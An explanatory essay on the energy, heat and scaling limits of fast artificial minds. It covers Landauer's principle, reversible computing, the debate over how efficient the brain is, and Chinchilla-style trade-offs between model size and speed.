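Physics sets a minimum for some of this energy. In 1961, Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

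k × T × ln 2

T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from one volt).

Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) explains where the limit comes from. Erasing a memory cell that could hold a 0 or a 1 leaves it holding a 0 in either case, so the computer has fewer possible states. The total number of possible states, which physicists measure as entropy, can't fall. The surroundings therefore have to gain the entropy that the computer loses, and the temperature determines how much energy each unit of entropy requires. A computer can store some entropy in its own parts for a while, but it eventually has to release it to keep running.

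Landauer's formula doesn't include time, so by itself it gives a fast mind and a slow one the same minimum energy per thought. Cannell argues that the practical minimum is much higher, because a computer needs its erasures to work nearly every time. Heat jostles the particles that store a bit, and the chance that one ends up in the wrong state falls exponentially with the energy separating the two states. The error rate is 49% at 0.02 electronvolts, about 1% at 0.1, and roughly one in 10¹⁷ at 1. Cannell therefore uses 1 electronvolt, about 50 times Landauer's minimum.

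*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer DaemonicSigil, disputed this. A reliable bit needs a large energy gap between its states, but a computer could in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, as an electric car does when it brakes. Cannell replied that every conventional computer loses that energy.

Both sides cited the engineer Michael Frank, who joined the comments on DaemonicSigil's later post, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. He explained that the statement Cannell relied on was about conventional designs, which throw the signal's energy away. More complicated methods could in theory get closer to Landauer's minimum, but they generally take more time. Frank added that most analyses of these methods leave out the energy used by the equipment that controls the erasure, which can be substantial.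 Cannell's claim therefore holds for the chips people make, but DaemonicSigil is right that the laws of physics don't require that much energy.

### Erasing quickly

Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated how much more a fast erasure takes. They treat a bit as a particle that drifts randomly between a left half and a right half, with its position standing for 0 or 1. To erase the bit, one pushes the particle to the left wherever it started. Pushing it quickly creates friction. The smallest possible average work, W, for an erasure that lasts a time τ satisfies:

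ln 2 + t₀ ÷ (2τ) ≤ W ÷ kT ≤ ln 2 + 2t₀ ÷ τ

Here t₀ is the variance of the particle's position divided by its diffusion coefficient, which is roughly the time the particle takes to wander from one side to the other. An erasure that lasts t₀ uses between 1.2 and 2.7 kT of energy, compared with Landauer's minimum of 0.69 kT. One that lasts a thousandth of t₀ uses about 500 kT. For very fast erasures, energy rises in proportion to speed, and power rises with the square of speed.

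Engineers can avoid much of this penalty by choosing a bit with a shorter t₀. Halving the distance the particle moves cuts t₀ to a quarter, and an electron moves much faster than an ion in water. The ultimate limit seems far away. *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) suggests that the shortest possible time to erase a bit is ħ/kT, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. At room temperature that is about 25 femtoseconds, or 1/40,000 of one tick of a 1-gigahertz clock.

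Experiments have approached Landauer's minimum, but only with slow, specially built devices. Proesmans and colleagues compared three experiments with their optimum and found that the extra energy was three to six times higher than necessary. Ordinary memory chips don't follow the formula. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (2024) cites measurements in real memory cells in which slower erasure produced more heat instead of less. This is probably because a powered cell leaks current the whole time. Running today's memory more slowly can therefore waste energy.

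### Computing without erasing

A reversible computer avoids Landauer's limit by erasing almost nothing. It keeps enough information at each step to work out the step before. When it finishes, it copies out the answer and runs the calculation backward, which returns its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. Riedel cites a 1989 method by Charles Bennett that converts any ordinary calculation into a reversible one and makes it two or three times slower.

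The hardware has to recover the energy in its signals too. A circuit can do this by raising the voltage gradually and then letting the charge flow back to the supply. If a switch lasts a time τ, and R is the circuit's electrical resistance, the loss is approximately:

energy lost per switch ≈ (R × C ÷ τ) × C × V²

The approximation works when τ is much longer than R × C, the circuit's natural charging time. Making each switch ten times slower cuts the energy lost per operation to a tenth and the power to a hundredth. Ten of these slow machines together match the original's throughput using a tenth of the power, but serial speed falls to a tenth.

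A mind at 1,000 times human speed could still gain a lot from this method, because that speed is slow for electronics. At 1 megahertz, a circuit that could switch in a few picoseconds has a microsecond for each step. By switching that slowly, it would in theory lose only a tiny fraction of the usual energy. At 1 gigahertz, it would have only a nanosecond for each step, so it could slow down a thousand times less.

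In practice, leakage and the control circuits would use up much of the saving. Riedel points out that reversible logic isn't worth having while a computer loses thousands of kT per operation for other reasons, as current ones do. Cannell described the field in 2023 as roughly one researcher, Frank, with some graduate students. Frank says that showing any of these designs is practical will take a lot more work.

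### How efficient the brain already is

If the brain wastes most of its energy, a more efficient machine could run the same mind much faster on the same power. Yudkowsky claimed in late 2021 that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. He blamed the thousands of ions that a neuron has to pump back across its membrane after each spike. Cannell quotes this claim in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and rejects it. He thinks the brain's efficiency is within a factor of about ten of the limit.

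On the best possible machine, a mind running 1,000 times faster than a person would need about 1 kilowatt if Cannell's figure is right, or 0.02 watts if Yudkowsky's is.

The two were measuring against different limits. At Landauer's minimum energy per erasure, 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. A half-million-fold gap implies that the brain needs only about 10¹⁶ erasures a second, or around ten per operation at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Yudkowsky's number is reasonable if an ideal machine could do each of the brain's operations with about ten erasures at the minimum energy.

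Cannell instead estimates how much power a conventional machine would use for the same operations. He treats a synapse as an analog multiplier, which represents a number by how many charged particles cross the membrane. Random noise makes that count inexact, so a precise result requires many particles. He calculates that 8 bits of precision takes about 100,000 particles, each with around 0.1 electronvolts. For the whole brain, this comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. Sending signals along the axons and dendrites takes up to another watt. The total is about a tenth of his 10-watt figure.

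In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong thread seeking technical criticism, it seemed impossible to Yudkowsky that a process with as many wasteful steps as synaptic signaling could be within a factor of a thousand of the limit. About 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each spike across a synapse, and the cells then have to pump them back. Cannell answered that the molecules do the calculation, so a precise analog synapse couldn't work with many fewer.

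DaemonicSigil replied that nothing forces a computer to multiply this way. The theoretical minimum energy for digitally multiplying two 8-bit numbers is below 0.32 electronvolts, thousands of times less than Cannell's figure for a synapse. But that minimum includes only the energy needed to erase the input bits. Cannell includes the energy used by the many switches inside a real multiplier and the wires between them, and he estimates that digital and analog multipliers use similar amounts of energy at about 8 bits.

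Cannell's estimate for wires is weaker. He divides a wire into pieces about a nanometre long and assumes that a signal loses up to an electronvolt in each. DaemonicSigil objected that thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Another participant tested the estimate on a commercial coaxial cable. Given 1 watt of input, 100 metres of the cable turn 0.906 watts into heat and could carry at most about 160 billion bits a second. That is 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower bound of 10 femtojoules.

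The cable example shows that the bound isn't a law of physics, but not that engineers could do as well inside a processor, because the cable is much thicker than any wire on a chip. The physicist Steven Byrnes explained that dividing the wire into pieces is a mistake because the pieces never hold separate bits. When a transistor raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once, so nothing has to copy or erase a bit at each piece.

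*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports that Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Erdil and a fourth critic each won $150. The organiser had once given a talk supporting Cannell's position but now thought Cannell's model of wires was probably invalid. He still found many of Cannell's points about the design of brains and computers sensible. The organiser calls himself a layman, so his verdict carries less weight than the arguments behind it.

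Cannell had already agreed that he should write "limits for conventional computation" instead of "thermodynamic limits", after a commenter objected that the old phrase suggests a barrier no invention could cross. He meant machines that lose the energy in their signals, as brains and current chips do, and he doubted that reversible machines would matter soon.

Three physicists whom Open Philanthropy consulted in 2020 thought that the brain is far from Landauer's own limit. Riedel noted that cells sometimes use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020) similarly points to the very complicated machinery a neuron uses to send a single bit along its axon. Jared Kaplan said that a brain near the limit would have to compute in some very different way from passing information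 between synapses. These opinions support Yudkowsky's claim of a large gap, but they don't test Cannell's narrower claim about conventional machines.

### Getting the heat out

Cannell also argues that a fast brain would overheat. He uses the Stefan–Boltzmann law, which gives the temperature at which a surface radiates heat as fast as it receives it:

power ÷ area = σ × T⁴

The Stefan–Boltzmann constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Cannell assumes a surface of 0.01 square metres radiating 10 watts, which gives a surface temperature of 364 kelvin, or 91 °C. At a million times the speed, the same surface would reach about 11,500 kelvin, twice the temperature of the sun's surface.

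The area is too small. A ball with the volume of a brain has a surface of about 0.05 square metres, which would lower the first temperature to around −27 °C. In 2023 a critic raised the more basic objection that neither brains nor chips lose heat mainly by radiation. Blood carries it out of the brain, and air or water carries it away from a chip. An H100 puts out 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon. The radiation formula gives it a temperature of 1,700 °C, but the coolant keeps it below 100 °C. Cannell replied that he meant the formula as a starting point, the temperature a device would reach without such cooling.

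Water cooling can easily remove the heat of a brain run a thousand times faster. Water flowing at 14 litres a minute, about the rate of a garden hose, can carry away 10 kilowatts while warming by 10 degrees. Designers can also spread the heat over a whole building, because at 1,000 times human speed signals still have time to cross 200 metres of fibre.

At a million times human speed, a signal has a nanosecond to arrive and can travel about 20 centimetres in that time. The machine would therefore have to be not much larger than a head, while using 10 megawatts, or far more if it needs a higher voltage. Removing 10 megawatts of heat would take 240 litres of water a second. Cannell's concern about heat is therefore serious for a millionfold speed-up of a whole brain, but not for a thousandfold one.

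In theory, running the machine colder wouldn't help much. At a tenth of room temperature, Landauer's minimum is ten times lower, but even an ideal refrigerator needs nine units of energy to move each unit of heat up to room temperature, which cancels the saving.

### What a fast mind would pay

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson expects the cost of running an upload, or "em", to be proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a person to a million times faster. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would pay 1,000 times as much per hour, but the same amount for each year it experienced.

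If a year of experience costs the same at every speed, how fast ems run depends on other considerations. Hanson expects most of them to choose a speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed. Ems who often talk to one another benefit from running at similar speeds, and distance causes more noticeable delays for faster ems. A response within a tenth of a second feels immediate to a person. For an em 1,000 times faster, the equivalent delay is a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light can travel 15 kilometres and back. Hanson therefore estimates that such ems can meet comfortably at distances of up to 15 kilometres.

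The proportional rule does not hold for very slow ems. Slowing an em down reduces the processing it needs, but it still needs memory to store its mind. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's estimate that slowing down stops being worthwhile between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed.

Short bursts of extra speed may also cost little. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson suggests that an em could speed up briefly if its hardware can absorb the heat. For example, warming a kilogram of silicon by 30 degrees takes about 21 kilojoules, so it could absorb 10 kilowatts for about two seconds. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as about 35 minutes.

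Present AI services don't follow Hanson's rule that cost is proportional to speed. Under that rule, the price per token would be the same at any speed, but fast modes cost more per token because fewer users share each chip. The rule fits hardware built to run one brain, in which every part is busy at every speed. Hanson also expects some ems to use reversible hardware, which, according to the book's summary, would need much less energy than a human brain at the same speed. These ems would use less energy for each thought if they thought more slowly.

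### One or two watts for a language model

A commenter on LessWrong estimated that a GPT-4-level model running at human speed uses 1 to 2 watts, a tenth or less of what a brain uses. The estimate is based on 1,200 to 1,400 watts per H100, including power for the rest of the data centre, divided among all the copies running at the same time.

OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's size, but we can check the estimate for models whose sizes are public. Suppose a copy writes 8.3 tokens a second, each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and an H100 runs at 40% of its peak of 990 trillion FLOP a second while using 1,300 watts in total.

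| Model | Parameters used per token | Power per copy at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 2 watts |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 10 watts |
| Brain-sized, using every parameter | 100 trillion | 5,400 watts |

The estimate of 1 to 2 watts is therefore right for a model that uses 18 to 37 billion parameters per token. It is too low if GPT-4 uses many more, or if the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At 10% of the chip's full rate, which is realistic when users send long texts, DeepSeek-V3 would need 8 watts per copy. That is still less than a brain uses, but at this speed DeepSeek-V3 also does far less computation per second than a brain does, by most estimates.

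Two watts is also only one copy's share of a much larger machine's power. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs at least nine H100s to hold its parameters, and with the rest of the data centre these use about 12 kilowatts. The share falls to 2 watts only when about 5,800 copies run at once. Running a single copy would still take all nine chips and several kilowatts, even if the copy wrote no faster than a person thinks.

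## The argument that large models trade size for speed

A brain-sized network would need far more power than DeepSeek-V3 because it is so much larger. In 2023, in an online discussion with Steven Byrnes, Cannell argued that the smaller network is the better choice for a machine. His argument has four steps:

1. How much a network learns depends mainly on the total computation that goes into training it.
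2. A fixed amount of computation can train a large network on a little experience or a smaller network on much more.
3. The human brain is far larger than its lifetime of experience warrants.
4. A machine therefore does better with a smaller network that runs faster, and speed is probably the greatest advantage of digital minds.

Cannell had written the first step as a formula in 2022:

capability ∝ operations per cycle × number of training cycles

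A network with a tenth of the connections does a tenth of the operations in each cycle, so the same budget allows ten times as many cycles. The formula requires the network's storage to be roughly proportional to the data it learns from.

Also in 2022, Cannell wrote that size generally matters more than speed for predicting the world. A fast network with a very small memory can't hold what it has learned, so it spends its computation relearning it. This seems to contradict his later advice, but both can be true if the best size is somewhere in the middle, with smaller networks needing more memory and larger ones needing more experience. The argument then depends on what that size is and whether the brain is above it.

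### Twenty tokens per parameter

Researchers have measured the best size of language model for a given amount of training computation. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine amounts of computation between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of several sizes with each amount. Smaller models could be trained on more text with the same computation.

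"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compared the losses of models of different sizes trained with the same compute budget, and repeated this for a range of budgets. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. At every budget, a mid-sized model had the lowest loss, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too few tokens. The best number of parameters and the best number of tokens both grew roughly with the square root of the budget. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, which is known as the Chinchilla rule.

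Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using most of any additional computation to make the model larger. With ten times the computation, they would have made a model 5.5 times larger and trained it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. The rate should fall over the course of a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length. That made training on less text look less effective than it was.

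The rule is named after Chinchilla, a model that tested it. Chinchilla used about the same computation as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, but it had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It scored higher than Gopher on nearly every test, including exam questions in 57 subjects, where it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. For language models, this is good evidence for Cannell's advice, because the smaller network performed better with about the same computation by training on more data.

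The rule has held up fairly well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original paper's parameter counts could be read in three ways, which differ by up to 15.2% for some models. The best ratio stays near 20 with all three. By a formula in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a model trained on ten times too much or too little text for its size has a loss only about 3% above the best. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two large runs to compare, and that the best size for very large compute budgets may be smaller than their rule predicts.

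### A brain-sized network on the same budget

Suppose a company has 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Cannell's estimate for GPT-4 and the top of his range for a human lifetime. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a network with 100 trillion parameters could read:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 17 billion tokens

At four words a second, a person would need 99 years to read that much. By the Chinchilla rule, the number of tokens should be 20 times the number of parameters, N:

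6 × N × 20N = 10²⁵, so N ≈ 290 billion

That network reads 5.8 trillion tokens. It is about 350 times smaller than the brain-sized one and reads about 350 times as much.

A newer formula allows a rough comparison of the two. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted this one to small language models:

loss = 0.5 + (P^3.75 + T^3.75)^(1/3.75)

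P = 1.75 ÷ (parameters ÷ 10⁸)^0.112

T = 1.40 ÷ (tokens ÷ 10¹⁰)^0.126

P is the part of the loss from having too few parameters, and T is the part from having too little text. Because of the high power, the larger of the two almost entirely determines the result. The table applies the formula to four ways of spending 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Parameters | Text | Time for a person to read it once | Calculated loss |
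|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.7 quadrillion tokens | 9.9 million years | 1.85 |
| 290 billion | 5.8 trillion tokens | 34,000 years | 1.31 |
| 100 trillion | 17 billion tokens | 99 years | 1.81 |
| 290 billion | the same 17 billion tokens, about 350 times over | 99 years | 1.79 |

These losses are only illustrative. Huang and colleagues fitted the formula to models of 60 to 271 million parameters and checked it on one of 778 million. They trained each model for at most four passes through its text. A network of 100 trillion parameters is more than 100,000 times the size of their largest model.

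With that caution, the table shows how both of Cannell's views can hold. The 1-billion-parameter network has far more text than it can use, while the brain-sized network has far too little to train all its parameters. The last row is harder to reconcile with his argument, because if the smaller network has only a lifetime's worth of text and reads it repeatedly, it does hardly better than the brain-sized network that reads it once. Nearly all the benefit of being small comes from reading new text rather than rereading the same text.

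Huang and colleagues found something similar within the range they tested. Their method, latent feedback, passes the result of a model's last layer for one token into the input for the next. In training, this means running some of the text through the model an extra time, which takes 20% to 27% more computation per token. The model improves about as much as if it had 10% to 19% more parameters, but using the same computation to train a larger ordinary model on the same text worked slightly better in every comparison. So when text is scarce, making a model larger can be a better use of computation.

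### Whether the brain is too large

The Chinchilla rule applies when model size can be traded freely for training text, but an animal can't trade brain size for more experience. A person has perhaps a billion seconds in which to learn, however small their brain is. If experience is fixed, a larger network always has a lower loss by the formula above, although each increase in size helps less than the one before.

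The rule also assumes that every parameter does the same work for every token, so a larger network needs more computation per token. A brain does work mainly at the synapses that receive a spike, so it can have many more synapses without a proportional increase in energy use. Cannell himself has written that energy limits a brain more than memory does. So 100 trillion synapses might be a sensible number for an animal's brain, even if a language model with 100 trillion parameters would be a waste of 10²⁵ FLOP.

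There is also no agreed way to count a brain's experience in tokens. Cannell estimated in 2022 that a person takes in about 6 billion tokens' worth of words by the age of 30, including the words they think to themselves. For 100 trillion synapses, that is 0.00006 tokens per synapse, more than 300,000 times below the Chinchilla ratio. But he also counted everything in bits, and those figures look quite different:

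| | Storage | Data by the end of training | Data per bit of storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain at about 30 | 10¹⁵ bits | 10¹⁶ bits, mostly sight | 10 bits |
| Chinchilla | 2 × 10¹² bits | 10¹³ bits of text | 5 bits |

By this count, the brain is about as well matched to its data as Chinchilla is, and Cannell said at the time that larger brains keep size and data in proportion, as leading artificial networks do. A year later he called the human brain "far off chinchilla scaling". These claims conflict unless he specifies which kind of data counts. Much of what people see is redundant, so the bit count probably overstates how much useful data the brain receives, while the word count leaves out nearly everything a child learns before it can talk. The claim that the brain is oversized is therefore the least secure step in the argument.

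A network that works more like a brain might also have a different best ratio of tokens to parameters. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* tested models whose artificial neurons either fire or stay silent, and found the lowest loss at 3.5 to 5.5 tokens per parameter. This is weak evidence about brains. The models were tiny, up to 36% of their neurons fired at a time, and the ratio ranged from 3.5 to 25 depending on the budget and on which parameters were counted. Even at 3.5 tokens per parameter, a network of 100 trillion parameters would need 350 trillion tokens, about 20,000 times what the budget in the example allows. At least for text, using spiking neurons doesn't come close to justifying a brain-sized network.

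### What developers have chosen

Since 2022, developers have moved well past the Chinchilla rule, in the direction of smaller models and more text.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
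| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | about 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 |

These cases aren't unusual. Huang and colleagues collected figures for 257 models. Among models that use all their parameters for every token, the median was 1,040 tokens per parameter for those with 1 to 10 billion parameters and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion.

Developers do this mostly for a reason other than Cannell's, so it supports Cannell less strongly than it seems to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a company may train a small model for longer than the rule recommends because the model will be cheaper to run for its many users. The *Cerebras-GPT* formula gives a model with 1,040 tokens per parameter a loss about 9% above the lowest possible for its training budget. The company accepts a worse model for the computation and recovers the difference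 through lower running costs. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that the savings are greater when the owner plans to have the model try each problem many times, because a smaller model gets more attempts for the same money. This also trades size for speed, but the trade happens when the model is run, after it has finished learning.

The largest models have kept growing in total size. They can do so because they are sparse, using only a few of their experts for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer with 128 experts that uses four at a time, or about 3%. Adding experts to the layer lets the model store more but barely changes the arithmetic per token. The team used its software to train a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 graphics chips, and reached 2.38 trillion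 in a short test.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives an example of how much computation this can save. A model called Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion of them for each token. It matches an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters while using less than a seventh of the computation. The paper also finds that models with more experts should be trained on more text for each parameter they use.

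Tao and colleagues found that their early software slowed down as they added experts, even though the useful work per token hardly changed, because the chips still had to store, update and synchronise all the parameters. But experts do weaken the claim that a fixed budget forces a choice between size and speed. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens for each parameter it uses and only 22 for each parameter it stores, so it can be counted as either a small network trained on twenty times as many tokens as the rule recommends or a large one that follows the rule almost exactly. A brain also stores far more than it uses at any moment, so in this respect the largest models have become more like brains since Cannell made his argument.

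### A small network for a small world

Cannell uses the board game Go as an example of a task that suits a small, fast network. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he points out that a tiny program can predict exactly what the board will look like after any move. He argues that beyond a small size, extra parameters don't help a network play, so a brain playing Go would waste nearly all of its capacity.

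He says AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, had about 5 million parameters, 20 million times fewer than a brain has synapses. By his count, AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 games between people. A professional who plays ten games a day for 30 years plays 110,000, so at that stage AlphaGo had learned from roughly one career's worth of games. It then played many more games against itself. AlphaZero used no human games and needed only about a day of training.

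If AlphaZero had played only a professional's 110,000 games that day, each of its 5,000 chips would have had to finish a game every 66 minutes. Many people play that fast. AlphaZero played far more games than this, so its chips did play faster than people, but much of its speed came from dividing the games among thousands of chips.

Cannell is surely right that Go is simpler than the world, but he gives no measurements showing that larger networks stop helping. Although the next position is easy to predict, the network has to learn to judge who will win from it, which is hard.

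The example also counts against his advice for general intelligence. In the same essay, he writes that there is no limit in sight to how much a larger network helps in modelling the real world, and that the brain's great size is ideally suited to the job. That same year, he told Byrnes that the brain was too big for its experience. The two statements are compatible only if real-world experience is the limiting factor, in which case a machine should get more of it before it is made larger.

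### Fast chimpanzees

Byrnes suggested that engineers could build a brain-like network three times the size of any human brain. He expected it to have much better insights because it could hold a more complicated thought in mind at once. People have to break such a thought into pieces and consider them in turn, so they can more easily miss connections between the pieces.

When Cannell answered that the computation would be better spent on a smaller, faster network, Byrnes replied that one human would do far better at science and technology than a large group of chimpanzees working together at enormous speed. It is therefore at least plausible that one network three times the size of a human brain would do far better than many human-sized ones running at high speed.

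Cannell agreed that scale brings new abilities. He estimated that a human brain gets about ten times as much effective training computation as a chimpanzee's, because it is three times larger, spends about twice as long learning, and has a slightly better design. But he thought the main difference was language and the culture it made possible. A chimpanzee learns from about 10⁸ seconds of its own life, and what it learned is lost when it dies. A person learns from about 10⁹ seconds, and spends much of that time learning what earlier people discovered and passed on. The experience available to each person therefore grows with the number of people who have lived.

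This explains why speed wouldn't help the chimpanzees much. If they can't pass on what they learn, a thousand fast lifetimes leave the group about where it started. But speed couldn't have produced the ability that mattered most, which came partly from a larger brain. Few people would expect a chimpanzee's brain to end up doing what a human brain does by running for ten times as long, though it should if total computation were all that counted. Cannell's own condition that storage should match the data gives a reason to doubt that it would.

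Byrnes then asked why the benefits of scale should stop at the human level, if going from chimpanzee to human had unlocked something as important as language. Cannell said that larger networks would gain new skills and more wisdom, but he didn't expect another change as big as language. Language had turned experience from something each animal collects alone into something that grows with the population, and bigger brains don't automatically bring another such change.

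His account of the one transition we know about is reasonable, but we can't tell from it whether there are others, because nobody has seen a mind much larger than a human one. His reply about working memory was that GPT-4 probably doesn't share the human limit and that this doesn't seem to have helped it much. But GPT-4 differs from people in so many other ways that we can learn very little from the comparison.

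Comparisons between animals could in principle separate size from speed. Cannell ranked several brains in 2022 by the computation they do while growing up:

| Animal | Synapses | Time to maturity | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 1 billion | 12 days | 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10 billion | 4 months | 10¹⁹ |
| Cat | 1.2 trillion | 8 months | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 trillion | 3 years | 2 × 10²² |
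| Human | 200 trillion | 32 years | about 10²⁵ |

The order matches most people's idea of which animals are cleverest, but Cannell assumed 100 steps a second for all of them, so the ranking can't show which brains are faster. He believes smaller animals generally have faster brains but gives no figures. The table is slightly more useful on training time. A raven has less than twice as many synapses as a cat but takes about five times as long to mature, and ravens use tools and seem to plan ahead.

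Size alone may not be enough. According to Cannell, the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a human, and may have more synapses in total. He thinks it falls short of human intelligence because it grows up faster and has little chance to use tools in the open ocean. This explanation fits his view that experience matters as much as size, but he offers it after the fact, and one species isn't enough to test it.

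### What clock rate has to do with it

When Cannell advises running a smaller model "much faster", it is easy to imagine a machine with a quicker clock. The comparison between the two networks doesn't involve the clock at all. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would take about 165 days to do 10²⁵ FLOP at the rate they achieved for DeepSeek-V3. If they had enough memory for either network, they could train both in that time:

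| Network | Text read in 165 days | Speed relative to a person reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion parameters | 17 billion tokens | 220 times |
| 290 billion parameters | 5.8 trillion tokens | 76,000 times |

Both rows have the same chips, clock rate and run length. The smaller network processes tokens 350 times faster only because it does 1/350 as much arithmetic on each one. A faster clock would shorten both runs, but the smaller network would still be 350 times faster.

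Both networks also read faster than a person only because the text already exists and the chips can work on many passages in parallel. In the comments on his essay, Cannell noted that graphics chips are much worse at speeding up a model's own experience, which he thought was a major limitation of current models.

Being small helps much less when steps have to happen in order. The same estimates that put a brain-sized network at 39 passes a second on 625 H100s put one copy of the 290-billion-parameter network at about 530. The smaller network is 350 times smaller but only 14 times faster, because fixed delays between the chips take up nearly all of each of its passes.

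Byrnes chose the case of scientists working on an unsolved problem. Part of their work is reading what others have written about it, which a small network can do hundreds of times faster than a brain-sized one on the same chips. The rest is new reasoning and new experiments. The small network is only about 14 times faster at a long chain of reasoning, and it has no speed advantage while waiting for an experiment to finish.
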